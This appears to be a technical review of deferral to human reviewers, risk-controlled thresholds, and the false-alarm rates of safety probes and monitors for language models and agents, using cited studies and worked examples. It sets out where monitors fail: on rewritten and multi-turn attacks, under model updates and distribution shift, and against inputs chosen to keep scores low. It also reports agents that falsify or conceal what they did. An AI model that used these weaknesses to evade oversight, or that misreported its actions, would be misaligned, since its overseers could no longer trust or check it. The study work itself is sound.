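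The harm outweighed the benefit because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, people answered correctly on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. On the easier photographs, most people already agreed with the model, so a correct prediction changed few answers. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure.

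The experiment also shows that human error on deferred cases can be far above the average. In the project's existing labels, individual volunteers were wrong on 3.9% of photographs. The participants who were told nothing were wrong on 41.6% of the deferred ones. The two groups were different people, and the sample was not drawn at random from the deferred photographs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a system designer who assumed a 3.9% human error rate on the deferred photographs would greatly underestimate it.

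The pilot by Strong and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that predictions do harm. This may be because their participants had to answer before they saw the model's view, while those of Bondi and colleagues saw it together with the photograph. Strong and colleagues also showed participants the model's reasons. Neither study varied the order, so this explanation is a guess, but asking for an answer first is an easy precaution. The evidence for announcing a deferral is mixed. Announcing it helped with a single question about a photograph, but clinicians missed more treatments when the announcement appeared next to other predictions.

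### When reviewers run out of time

The number of reviewers limits how many cases a system can defer. Bondi and colleagues built this limit into their deferral rule. The rule defers cases whose model scores fall within a range, chosen to give the highest accuracy without exceeding a set deferral rate. At the 1% rate, they estimate that review would take at most 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours for checking every photograph.

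A threshold chosen only for its selective risk may defer more cases than the staff can handle. Suppose the hospital defers 20 of every 100 reports, but the clinicians have time to read only 15. If the model's answers to the other 5 go into the record unchecked, and 30% of them are wrong, they add 1.5 mistakes. The clinicians have an error rate of 15%, so they make 2.25 mistakes on the 15 reports they read. The 80 reports that were not deferred contain another 1.6 mistakes, which brings the total error rate to 5.35%, compared with 4.6% if the clinicians had read all 20.

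The five unread reports also undermine the guarantee. The system has in effect decided 85 reports by itself and got 3.1 of them wrong, so its selective risk is 3.6%, well above the certified 2%. Holding the unread reports until a clinician is free would preserve the guarantee but delay the diagnosis. False alarms from safety monitors can overload reviewers in the same way.

### Limits on the errors that never reach a person

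*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to limit coverage times selective risk, which is the part of the total error that comes from kept cases. The system checks chest X-rays for 14 findings, such as fluid or a collapsed lung, and accepts or escalates the prediction for each finding separately. A small network estimates the chance of a mistake from the average prediction of five image classifiers, three measures of their uncertainty and disagreement, and a measure of how unusual the image is.

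With a limit of 5%, mistakes on accepted cases averaged 3.9% of all cases, at 91.3% coverage. When the system accepted everything, the average was 9.2%. Thirteen of the 14 findings met the limit, and pneumothorax (collapsed lung) exceeded it at 5.9%. With about 14,000 images for calibration and 28,000 for testing, chance would be unlikely to explain the pneumothorax result if the images were independent. But some patients have several images, which makes the results more variable.

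No radiologists took part, so the total error depends on how often they would be wrong about the escalated findings. It is 3.9% plus 8.7% times their error rate, or 5.2% if that rate is 15%. The averages imply that the model was wrong about roughly 61% of the predictions it escalated, since escalating 8.7% of all predictions removed 5.3 percentage points of error. For a yes-or-no finding, reversing those predictions would have been more accurate than keeping them. Better cut-offs for the original predictions might therefore have achieved some of the improvement without reviewers, although they could have changed the balance between missed and falsely reported findings.

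The router also worked with an existing AI agent, MedRAX, which otherwise decides what to escalate. On a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert, the router reduced accepted mistakes from 20.9% to 4.6% of cases, while coverage rose from 65.6% to 68.4%. Nine of 12 findings met the limit.

### Certified agreement with people

For some tasks, the right answer is whatever most people prefer. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studies language models that judge which of two texts is better. Its method guarantees that the judge agrees with the human majority on at least a chosen share of the pairs it decides. The method uses fixed-sequence testing with an exact binomial bound, so the guarantee holds with high probability over calibration sets.

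To compute the confidence score, the researchers prompt the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low if the simulated annotators disagree. A cheap model judges first and passes the pair to a stronger model when its confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

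The researchers tested the method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and an allowed failure rate of 10%. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and decided 55.7% of the pairs. When the researchers chose a threshold for GPT-4 without a statistical test, GPT-4 decided a similar share of the pairs, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

The certificate doesn't cover the remaining 44.3% of pairs, and *Trust or Escalate* sends none of them to people. Jung and colleagues found that the system tends to abstain on pairs that people also find subjective, so a single reviewer would often disagree with the majority on them. If that happened for 30% of these pairs, the reviewer would add 13.3 percentage points of disagreement to the 5.6 allowed for the judge. Asking several people about each pair would reduce the disagreement added by review, but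 would cost several times as much.

### Testing the whole path

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a target for the combined accuracy of the model and its reviewers. Their framework, READY, uses the total-error formula with success rates in place of error rates. It picks the cheapest threshold that meets the target on one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on another. The system qualifies if a 95% lower bound on the combined accuracy meets the target.

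Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to 16 AI agents that audit patient records. One audit question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent states its confidence, and low-confidence cases go to review. The audits didn't include reviewers' decisions, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify. The table shows four of the systems with a target of 76%.

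| Agent's model | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Estimated total accuracy | Lowest reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | none is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews. Its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.601 compared with 0.681 for Sonnet 5. The exact share of cases sent to review depends partly on luck, because agents tend to repeat a few round confidence values and an operator can place a threshold only between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five values, and it met the selection target only when the assumed reviewers decided every case.

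GLM-5.2, by contrast, kept 89% of cases, so its result depended almost entirely on its own measured accuracy. The estimate was just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%, and even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised that bound to the target.

Whether a system qualifies can depend on the assumption that reviewers are right about 90% of the cases they receive. If they were right about 75%, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. If they were right about only 55%, like the clinicians who saw a deferral message in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, none of the 16 systems would qualify. The 55% figure isn't a prediction for these reviewers, because auditing a record is a different task from treating a patient. Chatrath and colleagues point out that reviewers' accuracy may change with the threshold, because a different threshold sends them different cases.

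When reviewers' decisions are available, READY doesn't need the assumption, because the operator can count the whole system's mistakes and bound the total error directly. The hospital's clinicians would have to review the deferred reports with the same on-screen messages and the same time per report as in normal work, because a bound measured under easier conditions could be too low.

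## Can safety probes raise alarms at a rate overseers can review?

On a service that handles millions of requests, the hazard probes tested so far would raise far more alarms than people could review. Harmful requests are rare there, so even a low false positive rate produces many more false alarms than real detections. A probe is more useful as a first filter that selects requests for a slower, more accurate monitor to check. It can also alert people directly if there are few cases to watch or a large share of them are harmful.

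### 43 detections among 10,000 alarms

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answers or actions could have serious consequences. For training data, they had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a message that someone might send in each. They asked for the two messages to be as similar as possible, and varied the tone, length and language across pairs. They then dropped messages whose stakes were ambiguous or obvious from a single word such as "minor", which left about 8,000.

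On six other text datasets, including medical notes and records of tool use, the probe for Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916. But at an FPR of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model in the comparison detected 55%.

Half of the test cases were high-stakes. On a public service, the harmful share π would be much smaller, and it determines how many alarms are real:

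share of alarms that are real = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table applies the probe's rates, a TPR of 43% and an FPR of 1%, to one million interactions.

| Harmful interactions | Detected | False alarms | Alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 215,000 | 5,000 | 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 9,900 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 9,990 | 24 |
| 100 | 43 | 9,999 | 234 |

If 100 in a million interactions were harmful, overseers would find 43 of them among about 10,000 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours.

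Raising the TPR from 43% to 55% would barely help, because one alarm in 183 would be real instead of one in 234. The FPR would have to fall to about 0.04% for one alarm in ten to be real at a TPR of 43%, and the higher threshold required would also lower the TPR. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is that low would take at least 7,700 independent harmless requests.

The example assumes the probe's measured rates would apply to harmful requests on a real service. But high-stakes conversations can be harmless, such as requests for urgent medical advice, and these are probably much more common than misuse. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases from the test data, so the probe might raise more false alarms on real traffic, which contains them.

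### Which cases should a larger model check?

In McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, a larger language model checks the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, and the system averages the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well checking 40% of the conversations in the cascade as it did checking all of them alone. Even some models that were less accurate than the probe improved the results, which suggests that their mistakes differed from the probe's.

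Conversations with scores near the median are the least certain only if about half of all conversations are high-stakes. When harm is rare, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.916. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the 100,000 requests closest to the median would contain only one or two harmful ones, while the 100,000 with the highest scores would contain about 75.

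McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend selecting cases around the median in a deployed system. A cascade can instead forward the highest-scoring cases, use fixed thresholds, or predict how much the larger model would help, as *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* does. If an alarm only leads to another automatic check, McKenzie and colleagues consider a false positive rate of 20% to 40% reasonable. The probe detects many more high-stakes cases at those rates.

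### False alarms add up over a task

The number of false alarms also depends on how often a detector makes a decision. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the example of a detector that checks an industrial plant every 30 seconds, making 2,880 decisions a day. An FPR of 0.1% then means about 3 false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29.

An AI agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and a probe can raise an alarm at each of them. If each step of a harmless task raises an alarm with probability p, and the n steps are independent, the task raises at least one alarm with probability

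1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao, in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates this for an FPR of 5% per step:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks that raise an alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The steps of one task are rarely independent, so the alarm rate per step doesn't determine how many tasks overseers will have to review. If each of ten steps raises an alarm 5% of the time, the rate for the task can range from 5%, when all ten always raise alarms together, to 50%, when no two ever do. If one review covers the whole task, an operator can score each task by its highest-scoring step and set the threshold using those scores.

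Results for agents can mislead if they measure false alarms per step but detections per task. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents truthfully report what they did in everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase. A language model judged each report against a record of the agent's actions. The researchers then ran transcripts from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained linear probes on its activations to detect deception. One probe was for falsification, meaning claims that the record contradicts, and two others were for concealment and evasive wording.

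The first two rows of the table give the share of deceptive trajectories that the probes detected. The last row is an estimate of how many honest trajectories would raise an alarm if turns were independent and each trajectory had 16 of them, the average across the nine models in the benchmark.

| | FPR of 1% per turn | 2% per turn | 5% per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe (AUROC 0.979) | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
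| All three probes combined (AUROC 0.943) | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| Honest trajectories that would raise an alarm | 15% | 28% | 56% |

At a false-positive rate of 2% per turn, the falsification probe detects more than half of the false reports, but it could also flag more than a quarter of the honest trajectories. The share of honest trajectories flagged is probably lower, since turns in the same trajectory tend to resemble each other. The detection rates are also uncertain because the test had only 37 trajectories with falsification. At the 1% setting, the probe detected 7 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 35% for the detection rate.

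### Four monitors with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao tested whether monitors keep to a false-alarm limit when their thresholds are fixed before the test. The study covers four settings with different alarm units:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Harmless calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, the data of McKenzie and colleagues | whether an input is high-stakes | one input | 69 |
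| LASR | whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | one request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction in a tool's output | one test case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser agent will fail at its task | one task template | 23 |

"Harmless" here means that the event the monitor looks for didn't happen. Gao compared monitors that used only the text, only activations, or both combined.

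Each threshold is one of the highest scores among the harmless calibration units. With 100 units, it is the second-highest score for a 5% limit on false alarms and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. If future units come from the same distribution, the true false-alarm rates are at most 4.7% and 8.9%, with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, a 5% limit needs at least 59 harmless units and a 10% limit needs at least 29. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23, so Gao couldn't set a threshold for either limit, even though the activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

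The next table shows what happened on the test data in the other three settings.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High stakes, text and activations | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
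| Refusals, text and activations | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |

On AgentDojo, the mean-activation probe had the highest AUROC (0.922) but was the least useful, detecting none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold for a 5% limit. This is partly because its AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. But a probe can have a high AUROC and detect nothing even when both measures use whole cases. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but no threshold with an FPR below 8% detects any harmful cases.

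The other AgentDojo monitors instead exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms. The last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, and the text monitor and the combined monitor each did so in 15. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets therefore probably came from different distributions, even though the agent, the code and the thresholds were the same. The text monitor also exceeded the limit, so the problem isn't specific to activations.

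False alarms can also affect mostly one group of users. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised two false alarms on AgentDojo, both in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Its FPR was 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text monitor raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs and 11 points for refusals. Some requests in the refusal test had appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that hadn't. At the 10% limit, the gains were smaller, and the gain for high-stakes inputs could have been due to chance. The text monitor for high-stakes inputs used only word statistics, so a stronger text classifier might have reduced the gain.

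Training a probe for low false-alarm rates may also work better than training it for a high AUROC. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank cases well only where the FPR was below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81.1% of the refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

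The study has several limitations. Gao had seen earlier results for the first two settings before analysing them. AgentDojo had 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The two agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test covered only one type of attack. Gao didn't choose the four settings at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often probes fail in general.

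The AgentDojo results also depend on using ten attempts as the alarm unit, which represents a system that may retry a task. When Gao used a single attempt instead, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten it was. No human reviewers took part, so the study measures how many alarms they would receive but not how well they would handle them.

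### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their cyberattack probes by weighting three error rates: 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, one missed attack would raise the miss rate about 10,000 times as much as one false alarm on an ordinary request would raise the false-alarm rate. After weighting, one missed attack would therefore count about as much as 1,000 false alarms on ordinary requests.

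The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to detect attacks, with the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Test data | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | false alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
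| Short attack requests | misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in long inputs | misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests rewritten to avoid detection | misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well as the language model on short attack requests and better on attack requests in long inputs, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But it misses twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the language model does.

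The best pooling method also depends on the threshold. Attention pooling is prone to false alarms on long inputs, but the plain attention probe raised none there at the threshold Kramár and colleagues chose for it. At that threshold, it also missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs.

On a large service, neither monitor could send its alarms straight to human reviewers. At the rates for ordinary coding requests, the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 3,000. The two-threshold cascade, which sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. However, the uncertainty is large enough that most of the differences between operating points could be due to chance.

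### Thresholds from the wrong prompts

An operator who tests a probe only on tidy example prompts can greatly underestimate its FPR. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) evaluated four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold to give an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations.

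The table gives results for a linear probe on four language models, with detection rates averaged over twelve families of attacks. For the last two columns, the researchers reset the threshold using prompts from ToxicChat.

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, reset to 5% FPR | Detected, reset to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
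| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the FPR to about 9%, but these rates are all higher. Another detector's FPR reached 27% on ToxicChat. The probe's high detection rates with the Dolly threshold came partly from raising two to five times as many false alarms as intended. After the researchers reset the threshold to a 1% FPR, no internal detector found more than 41.6% of the attacks on average, although some had an AUROC above 0.95.

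These averages also cover large differences between attack families. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, the detector found less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family at the 5% setting, even though its AUROC for that family was 0.85 or higher. In such cases, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks the detector finds. One detector found 11% of the prompts in a family at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because the rest had scores just below the first threshold.

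Tehabsim and colleagues count detected attack prompts rather than prevented harm, and some of those prompts might not have produced a harmful answer. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of giving usable help.

### Using a probe as a first filter

Many false alarms from a first filter are acceptable if the next check is automatic and the operator can afford to run it. In the bell-curve example, the 100,000 requests with the highest scores contain about 75 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose a larger model checks these requests, detects 80% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Overseers would then find 60 harmful requests among about 1,060 alarms, compared with 43 among 10,000 for the probe alone.

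The larger model's FPR has to be measured on the harmless requests that the probe passes to it, since these look the most suspicious. If the model flagged 10% of them, there would again be about 10,000 false alarms. The two monitors therefore need to make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. The study's probe, which reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations, stopped attacks almost as well as a classifier built on a small language model. It flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did, but its alarms only sent cases to a second stage, which averaged the scores of the probe and the small classifier.

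Better training data can remove many of a probe's false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for detecting malicious instructions in an agent's tool outputs. A standard probe flagged 80% of "clean twins", which match attacked conversations but contain no attack, and 98% of harmless texts that resemble an attack. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data and changing the classifier reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. The test examples were deliberately difficult, so the rates on ordinary traffic would be lower.

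The same researchers simulated a filter for traffic in which 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. They assumed a second check catches every attack it receives. With about the same number of checks, the new probe stopped 95% of the successful attacks, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from the classifier, which stopped 91% even with the standard training data. The additional examples mainly reduced false alarms.

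The monitored model can also do the second check itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation right after responding. At an FPR of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they aren't directly comparable to the 43% for McKenzie and colleagues' probe. The assessment also includes a priority score, so overseers can read the most urgent cases first.

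OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses several such stages to monitor the company's own use of its models. Activation probes come first, then a model reviews cases, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Alerting people directly

A probe can alert overseers directly when there are few cases to watch. If a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a day and its probe flags 1% of the harmless ones, one person could review the resulting 10 or so false alarms a day. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than 1%, the company would need at least 299 independent harmless tasks of the kind its agents normally perform. It would have to use the highest probe score from each task, because one review covers the whole task.

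How useful these alarms are depends on how often the agents do something harmful. If 1 task in 100 is harmful and the probe detects 43% of those, about 4 of every 14 alarms are real. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the overseer finds a harmful task about every 23 days, after reviewing about 230 false alarms. In both cases, 57% of harmful tasks raise no alarm, so the company needs another way to find them.

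## Do the guarantees survive deployment?

A guarantee from a calibration set holds in deployment only while new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Over time, the mix of cases, the right answers or the model can change. Fresh labels can fix much of this, but people usually review only the deferred cases, so errors among the accepted ones stay hidden unless someone audits a sample of them. Some methods make no assumption about future cases, but they limit only a long-run rate and need continuing feedback on the system's decisions.

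### What exchangeability requires

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability fails if reports get harder over the year, because a hard report is then more likely to come late than early.

Suppose 600 of the hospital's 1,000 calibration reports are clear and 400 have hedged wording. As before, the system keeps 600 reports and gets 6 of them wrong. The hospital then takes on a clinic whose radiologists hedge more often, and hedged reports rise to 800 in every 1,000. The system still keeps the same share of each kind of report and makes mistakes at the same rate on each kind.

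| | Reports at calibration | Kept | Wrong | Reports later | Kept | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 540 | 3 | 200 | 180 | 1 |
| Hedged | 400 | 60 | 3 | 800 | 120 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 6 | 1,000 | 300 | 7 |

Selective risk rises from 1% to 2.3%. The calibration data gave a 95% upper bound of 1.96% on this risk for a threshold fixed in advance, so the hospital had a valid certificate for a 2% target. It now misses that target, although neither the probe nor the model has changed. Coverage has fallen from 60% to 30%, a warning sign the hospital can see without labels. The share of all reports that the system keeps and gets wrong rises only from 0.6% to 0.7%, because the probe defers most of the additional hedged reports.

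Researchers often test a guarantee by shuffling one dataset and splitting it into calibration and test cases. Shuffling makes the two sets exchangeable, so the test can't reveal failures that occur when deployment data differ from calibration data. On AgentDojo, where the calibration and test cases probably came from different distributions, false alarms exceeded their limit.

### Changes in the cases, the labels and the model

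If the mix of cases is all that changes, the old labels are still useful. The hospital can weight each calibration report by how much more common that type of report has become. A clear report gets a weight of 200/600, or 1/3, and a hedged one gets 800/400, or 2. The weighted counts are then 7 errors among 300 kept reports, which gives an estimate of the new selective risk without any new grading by clinicians. Feng and colleagues propose similar weights for their phone agent, based on how often each app appears in calibration and in use. They cap the weights because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the result. The hospital's estimate also depends mostly on a small group, the 60 hedged reports that the system kept. Three of those were errors, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 12% for such reports.

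The relation between activations and labels can also change. For example, the hospital might adopt a stricter definition of a narrowed opening. The reports read as they did before, so the activations, scores and coverage stay the same, but some answers that used to be right are now wrong. No check on unlabelled reports can detect this, and weighting the old labels doesn't help because they follow the old definition, so the hospital has to grade new reports under the new one.

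Updating the model causes a different problem, because the same report then produces different activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the language model without changing the probes or thresholds. In the first phase, the false positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by half or more in another. The two phases used different kinds of update and different input formats, so it isn't clear why the rate doubled less often in the second. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

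An operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed this, because it changed by at most 0.0058 in these 18 comparisons. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would increase the false positive rate to 15%. In Shire and Kim's second phase, the mean and spread of the harmless scores after the update were enough to predict the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons.

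A hazard probe's threshold is easy to repair. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and resets the threshold using their new scores. This needs no new labels, because a harmless prompt stays harmless when the model changes. In the first phase, resetting the threshold brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe still detects requires labelled harmful prompts. A correctness probe takes more work, because the new model may answer the same questions differently and someone has to grade the new answers.

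Some updates also damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make an old probe much less accurate, but that retraining the probe on the new activations recovers most of the loss. The activations usually still contain the information, but in a direction that the old probe's weights no longer match. Other probes work on the new model without retraining. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found this for models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Reusing a probe this way assumes that the new model represents harmfulness similarly enough to the old one for the same linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Even if it does, the old threshold may be wrong for the new model.

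Inputs or training that someone has chosen to keep a probe's score low fall outside every guarantee that depends on exchangeable calibration cases.

### Guarantees for each group

Even before the new clinic's reports arrived, the system was wrong on 5% of the hedged reports it kept. Its average error rate was still 1% because nine in ten of the kept reports were clear. If patients from one clinic or with one condition tend to get hedged reports, those patients face most of the risk of an unchecked mistake.

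Setting a separate limit for each group addresses both this problem and the changing mix. Overall selective risk is a weighted average of the groups' selective risks, so if the risk is at most 2% for both clear and hedged reports, it is at most 2% for any mix of the two. This holds as long as the error rates within the groups stay the same, and the operator must know which group each new case belongs to.

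Each group needs its own labels, however, with at least 149 error-free kept cases for a 2% limit. Hedged reports make up 40% of the calibration reports, and the system keeps only 15% of them, so the hospital would have to grade about 2,500 reports to collect 149 kept hedged ones. At the current threshold, about 7 of those 149 would be wrong, so the hospital would also have to raise the threshold for hedged reports or defer them all. Making the guarantee hold for several groups at once adds fewer labels than this. With five groups, each test gets a failure probability of 1% instead of 5%, which raises the minimum from 149 to 228 error-free kept cases per group.

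In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arrange groups in a tree, from all questions down to questions of one subject and difficulty. The system first checks each question against the threshold of its most specific group. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question doesn't pass it, the system tries the next broader group. Groups with fewer than 30 calibration cases get no threshold of their own. Even with a 10% error limit, a single group needs 29 kept cases without an error to certify a threshold.

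When the mix of groups shifted, a single threshold for all questions broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. On the science questions of ARC, the tree never broke the limit in 500 trials with either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. The tree's coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-4B abstained every time.

The formal guarantee is weaker than a risk limit for every group. If a hedged report fails its own group's threshold but passes a broader group's, the theorem limits only the average risk among the cases decided by the broader group's threshold, and the mistakes there could all be on hedged reports. Salem and colleagues correct for the number of groups but not for the 100 candidate thresholds they try in each group, so a threshold can still pass by luck, as it can with COIN.

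### Mistakes that nobody reviews

Recalibration requires labeled cases from deployment, but clinicians ordinarily label only the deferred ones. Suppose the hospital's system receives 1,000 reports a month, answers 600 itself and defers 400 to clinicians. If the error rate among the 600 rises from 1% to 4%, the system puts 24 wrong answers into the record each month instead of 6, and clinicians see none of them. Reviewing the 400 deferred reports can't reveal the change, because the guarantee covers only reports that score above the threshold.

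Random audits fill the gap. If a clinician also checks a random 5% of the kept reports, that adds 30 readings a month. The clinician would find an average of 1.2 of the 24 mistakes, and each one found stands for about 20 in the record. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, since there is a 29% chance that a month's audit finds no mistakes. Collecting even the minimum of 149 audited reports for a new 2% certificate would take five months.

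Gibbs and colleagues use such audits to adjust the threshold continuously. Their simplest method sends every case below the threshold to a person and spot-checks each case above it with probability γ. It aims to let at most a share α of the model's errors escape review. Right answers never move the threshold. When a person finds an error, the threshold changes by

- −ηα if the case was below the threshold
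- +η(1 − γ − α)/γ if a spot-check found it above the threshold

where η is a step size. Dividing by γ makes up for the errors above the threshold that nobody checked. With α = 10%, γ = 5% and η = 0.01, an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001, and one found by a spot-check raises it by 0.17. The threshold therefore settles where people find 170 errors below it for every one that a spot-check finds above it. That one error stands for about 20, of which 19 escape. The escaped share is then 19 out of 190 errors, or 10%.

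The guarantee needs no assumption about the cases, so it holds even if the mix, the labels and the model all change. After an expected n errors, the escaped share differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

In the example this is 120/n, so the theorem allows a gap of 10 percentage points after 1,200 errors and 1 point after 12,000. A model that makes 60 errors per 1,000 reports would need 200,000 reports to reach the 1-point limit. A larger η reduces the number of reports needed but makes the threshold jump further after each spot-check. When errors are rare, Gibbs and colleagues recommend a variant that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all reports. Its allowed gap is 120 divided by the number of reports, which is 1 point after 12,000 reports.

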